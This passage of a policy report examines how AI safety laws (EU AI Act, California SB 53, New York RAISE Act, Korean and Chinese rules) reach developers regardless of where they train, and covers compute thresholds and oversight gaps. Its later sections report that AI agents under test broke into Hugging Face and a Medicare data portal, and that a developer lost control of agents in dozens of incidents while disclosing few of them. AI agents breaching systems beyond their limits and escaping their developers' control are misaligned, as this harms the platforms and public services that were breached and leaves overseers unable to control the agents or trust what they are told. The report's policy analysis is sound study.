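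Singapore has chosen users. It gave scarce capacity to a consortium that included ByteDance, which helped a Chinese developer compute there, and it could have favored someone else. Malaysia also influenced who could rent space when it advised operators to shut out the seven companies on an American blacklist, and it could send operators a list of its own. A parliament could go further and require a licence for any large training run. Malaysia's lack of such rules shows that its government has not sought this power, not that it is unable to obtain it.

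The supplier's control also has gaps. Chinese companies obtained chips despite an American ban, and the Shanghai site suggests that some of the newest ones are already in China. The evidence that the November rule works is only a few weeks old and consists mainly of a canceled deal, a small fall in prices and anonymous forecasts. Better evidence will come after the licence deadline of February 17.

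China's government also helps decide where its companies train. *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* reports that it has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers. It restricts sending personal data abroad, which keeps some training at home. If Chinese chips improve enough, Beijing could tell its developers to stop renting data centers in Southeast Asia. Malaysia and its neighbors would then lose these training runs through a decision that neither they nor the United States made.

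## Safety laws that follow the developer or the market instead of the site

A Beijing company that trains a chatbot on rented chips in Malaysia still has to pass a Chinese security assessment before offering it to the public in mainland China. Most AI safety laws similarly apply because of who developed a model or where people use it, so a developer can't avoid them by choosing another data center.

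| Law | What brings a developer under it | Compute threshold for the main safety duties | Would training abroad change the duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Offering a model in the EU | 10^25 FLOP | No |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model above the threshold | 10^26 FLOP | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a model at least partly in New York | 10^26 FLOP | Only if the developer also kept the model out of New York |
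| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Affecting the Korean market or Korean users | 10^26 FLOP | No, if Koreans use the model |
| China's generative AI measures | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | None | No |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The company must document how it built the model and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If it trained the model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The company must then test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Only the duty to protect infrastructure directly concerns data centers, and it applies whether they are inside or outside the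 EU.

These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that this delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

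The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, require a company to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators request access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, including access beyond what the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging so that the company can't see what the evaluators are testing. A developer with its servers in Texas could provide most of this access over a network, so EU officials would not need American permission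 to enter the data center.

The AI Office has started gently. The European Commission calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

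### California, New York and federal preemption

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, and its definition does not mention where the training happens. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also report certain safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. On the Carnegie figures, the chips in a 100 MW site initially earn that much in about four hours.

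A developer could object that a state may not regulate training outside its borders. The US Constitution limits state laws that burden interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs affected. That law regulates sales in California, so it is an imperfect precedent for a law on developers. The question may never matter much, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California.

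New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and later amendments made it similar to California's law, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Training a model in the state could therefore bring a developer under the act, but a developer that moved the training run to Ohio would still be covered if New Yorkers could use the model.

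The federal government may override both state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since then and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

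Congress can override state laws. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft covers state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so it would probably override SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress passed such a bill without equivalent federal duties, American developers could have more duties under EU law than under federal or state law.

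### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Large foreign AI companies with no office in the country must appoint a local representative. An American developer with many Korean customers would therefore have the same duties whether it trained in Ulsan or Texas. A French developer that trained in Ulsan but offered the model only in Europe might have no duties under the act. Hosting the training run might then give South Korea no additional authority under its AI law.

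China's main rules for generative AI, which date from 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. Services that could influence public opinion, which in practice include the major chatbots, must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. If a foreign service breaks the rules, regulators can have it blocked.

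Chinese officials can test a service before its launch, which the American state laws do not provide for. But the tests mainly concern political and illegal content. They were not designed to show whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or would escape its developer's control.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Older laws can still depend on where the computing happened. In January 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a British company, in the English High Court, accusing it of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's pictures without permission.

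British copyright law generally covers only copying in the United Kingdom, and Stability argued that all the training had happened elsewhere. McDonagh (2026) explains in *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* that Stability was registered in the UK and had developers there, but neither fact was enough to sustain Getty's claim. According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty eventually acknowledged that it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped the claim shortly before closing submissions in June 2025. CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* reports that the judge later formally dismissed it. No court decided whether the training would have been illegal in Britain.

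Getty still had an argument based on the British market. Stability had made the model's weights available for download in the UK, which Getty said amounted to importing an infringing copy. In November 2025 the judge accepted that an intangible object, such as a set of weights, could be an "article" under the copyright act. But she found that these weights did not contain copies of Getty's pictures, so the claim failed. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, about watermarks in images the model had generated for users in Britain. Its appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes.

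If a safety law regulates training but doesn't cover training done abroad, a domestic company may be able to avoid it by renting chips in another country. The EU tried to prevent this in the AI Act. According to the act's preamble, a company that offers a model in the EU needs a copyright policy regardless of where it trained the model. A preamble guides courts but does not bind them, so a developer could still contest how far the duty extends.

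### Capable models below the thresholds

Four of the five laws use the amount of computing in a training run to determine which models need the most attention. A developer can estimate that amount before training starts, but nobody can measure a model's dangerous capabilities until it exists. A training run at the 200 MW site in the earlier examples would pass the EU's threshold after about two days and the American and Korean thresholds after three weeks.

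Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a model can be among the world's best and still fall below three of the four thresholds. SB 53 would not require a safety report for such a model, even if the law covers its developer because of a larger one. Kimi K2, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, is also below the EU's threshold.

Whether a model crosses a compute threshold also depends on which computing counts toward it. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. If a developer used 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model would be just over the law's threshold of 10^26, although neither stage would exceed it alone. The law does not specify whether to count the computing used when a larger model generates training data for a smaller one. The European Commission's guidelines on the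 EU AI Act generally do count it.

If the computing needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as Egan estimates, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in about 27 months (8 × log₂ 10). The EU's lower threshold would therefore keep covering models with that capability for about two years longer, but it would also cover more models that pose little danger during that time.

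The European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or number of users. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. South Korea set its threshold by decree, so its government can lower it without a new act. A legislature could also cover companies based on how much they spend on AI research, which would bring in all of a large developer's models, however efficiently it trained them.

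### What regulators can see before release

A developer may use a new model inside the company for months before selling it. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A law that applies only once a model is on sale would not cover an incident like that.

The EU's authority over models that have not reached the market is unsettled. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and the European Commission says developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But according to Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market. The AI Office has a good case for examining a model that its developer plans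 to sell in Europe. If the developer plans to keep the model for its own researchers, it could argue that the act does not apply.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent violation and a risk of serious damage. The regulation does not mention stopping a training run, but its list of measures is open-ended, so the Commission could try to order a stop. No court has ruled on whether it may.

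SB 53 deals with internal use more directly by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state would learn about an unreleased model from these summaries, but only what the developer chose to include. The act gives the state no right to test the model, and a nine-week run could start and finish between two summaries.

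### Where oversight came from in 2026

The most informative look inside a developer in 2026 happened at the developer's invitation. Anthropic gave METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, access to internal data on how fast its AI development was accelerating. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

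The evidence METR reviewed was in Anthropic's records, so the location of the servers did not matter. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could criticize Anthropic but could not make it change anything.

The White House has also relied on companies' consent. In September 2026 it signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with leading AI companies. On December 3 it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

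All six companies are American, and the federal government has many ways to pressure an American company that breaks its commitments. The commitments concern how the companies are run, so they apply whether a company trains its models in Texas or Abu Dhabi. But each company picks and pays its own auditor, and breaking a voluntary promise is not in itself illegal.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, subpoenaed the company on September 30 and sued it on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says about 700 agents took part in the two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face. It also says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, a subpoena to the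 company's headquarters revealed more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had not made public.

The suit relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which are much older than SB 53. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so counting each of 80 incidents as one violation would give only $400,000. Courts can count violations in ways that give far higher totals. Bonta is also asking for OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations and for court orders to change how it operates, which would matter more to the company. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

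California's authority over OpenAI comes from the company's presence in the state and its dealings with the public there, so the state does not need to show that the agents ran on Californian servers. If the state wins in court, an order could cover tests that OpenAI runs anywhere.

Australia had much weaker laws to rely on. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

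The incident harmed an Australian public service, so Australia had a strong legal claim over it but lacked information. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the location of OpenAI's servers affected the delay. An Australian data center full of OpenAI's chips would have helped only if the agent had run there and someone had been watching it. A duty to tell the victims promptly would have helped more. Incident reports under California's law go to the state, and those under EU law go to Brussels, so a country without its own reporting law depends on those governments, or the company, to pass on the news.

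Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about the attack on Hugging Face from "a company blog post", according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. At the time, the AI Office was still weeks away from having the power to enforce the act.

### Whether legal duties need a physical backstop

Baker and colleagues want verification at the site because governments may not trust what developers tell them, and the same worry applies to safety laws. A developer could leave a model out of its reports, or give evaluators a safer version than the one its staff are using. If nobody checks the chips, regulators may never learn about the other version.

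Fines can also be hard to collect from a company with no assets the regulator can seize. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €30.5 million. Clearview replied that the decision was unenforceable because it had no premises or customers in the EU.

Legal action can also be slow. A nine-week training run that began on July 21, the day OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident, would have finished eight days before California served its subpoena. A judge can issue an emergency order within days, but someone must first learn enough to request one.

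The main reply is that leading developers have a lot to lose. The EU could fine a company with $40 billion in annual turnover up to $1.2 billion, more than the nearly $800 million that the operator of a 200 MW site would lose if the site stood idle for two months. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, but it blocked ChatGPT in Italy, made changes to satisfy the regulator, and restored the service about four weeks later.

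Regulating through market access has limits too. A developer can decide that releasing a model in a market isn't worth the trouble, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its Llama models from the EU. Withdrawing a model also achieves little once the developer has published its weights, since people can keep running the copies they have downloaded.

Courts ultimately depend on physical force, but they can use it against a company's executives and bank accounts even when its chips are elsewhere. This works well when the company's staff and money are in the court's jurisdiction and the company is known to be doing something wrong.

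A law that relies on access to a market works badly against a secret training run, or one that a government carries out for itself. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and a state that trains a model for its own army has no customers to lose. Outsiders would need intelligence or access to the site to detect such a run, and they could not count on that state's courts to stop it.
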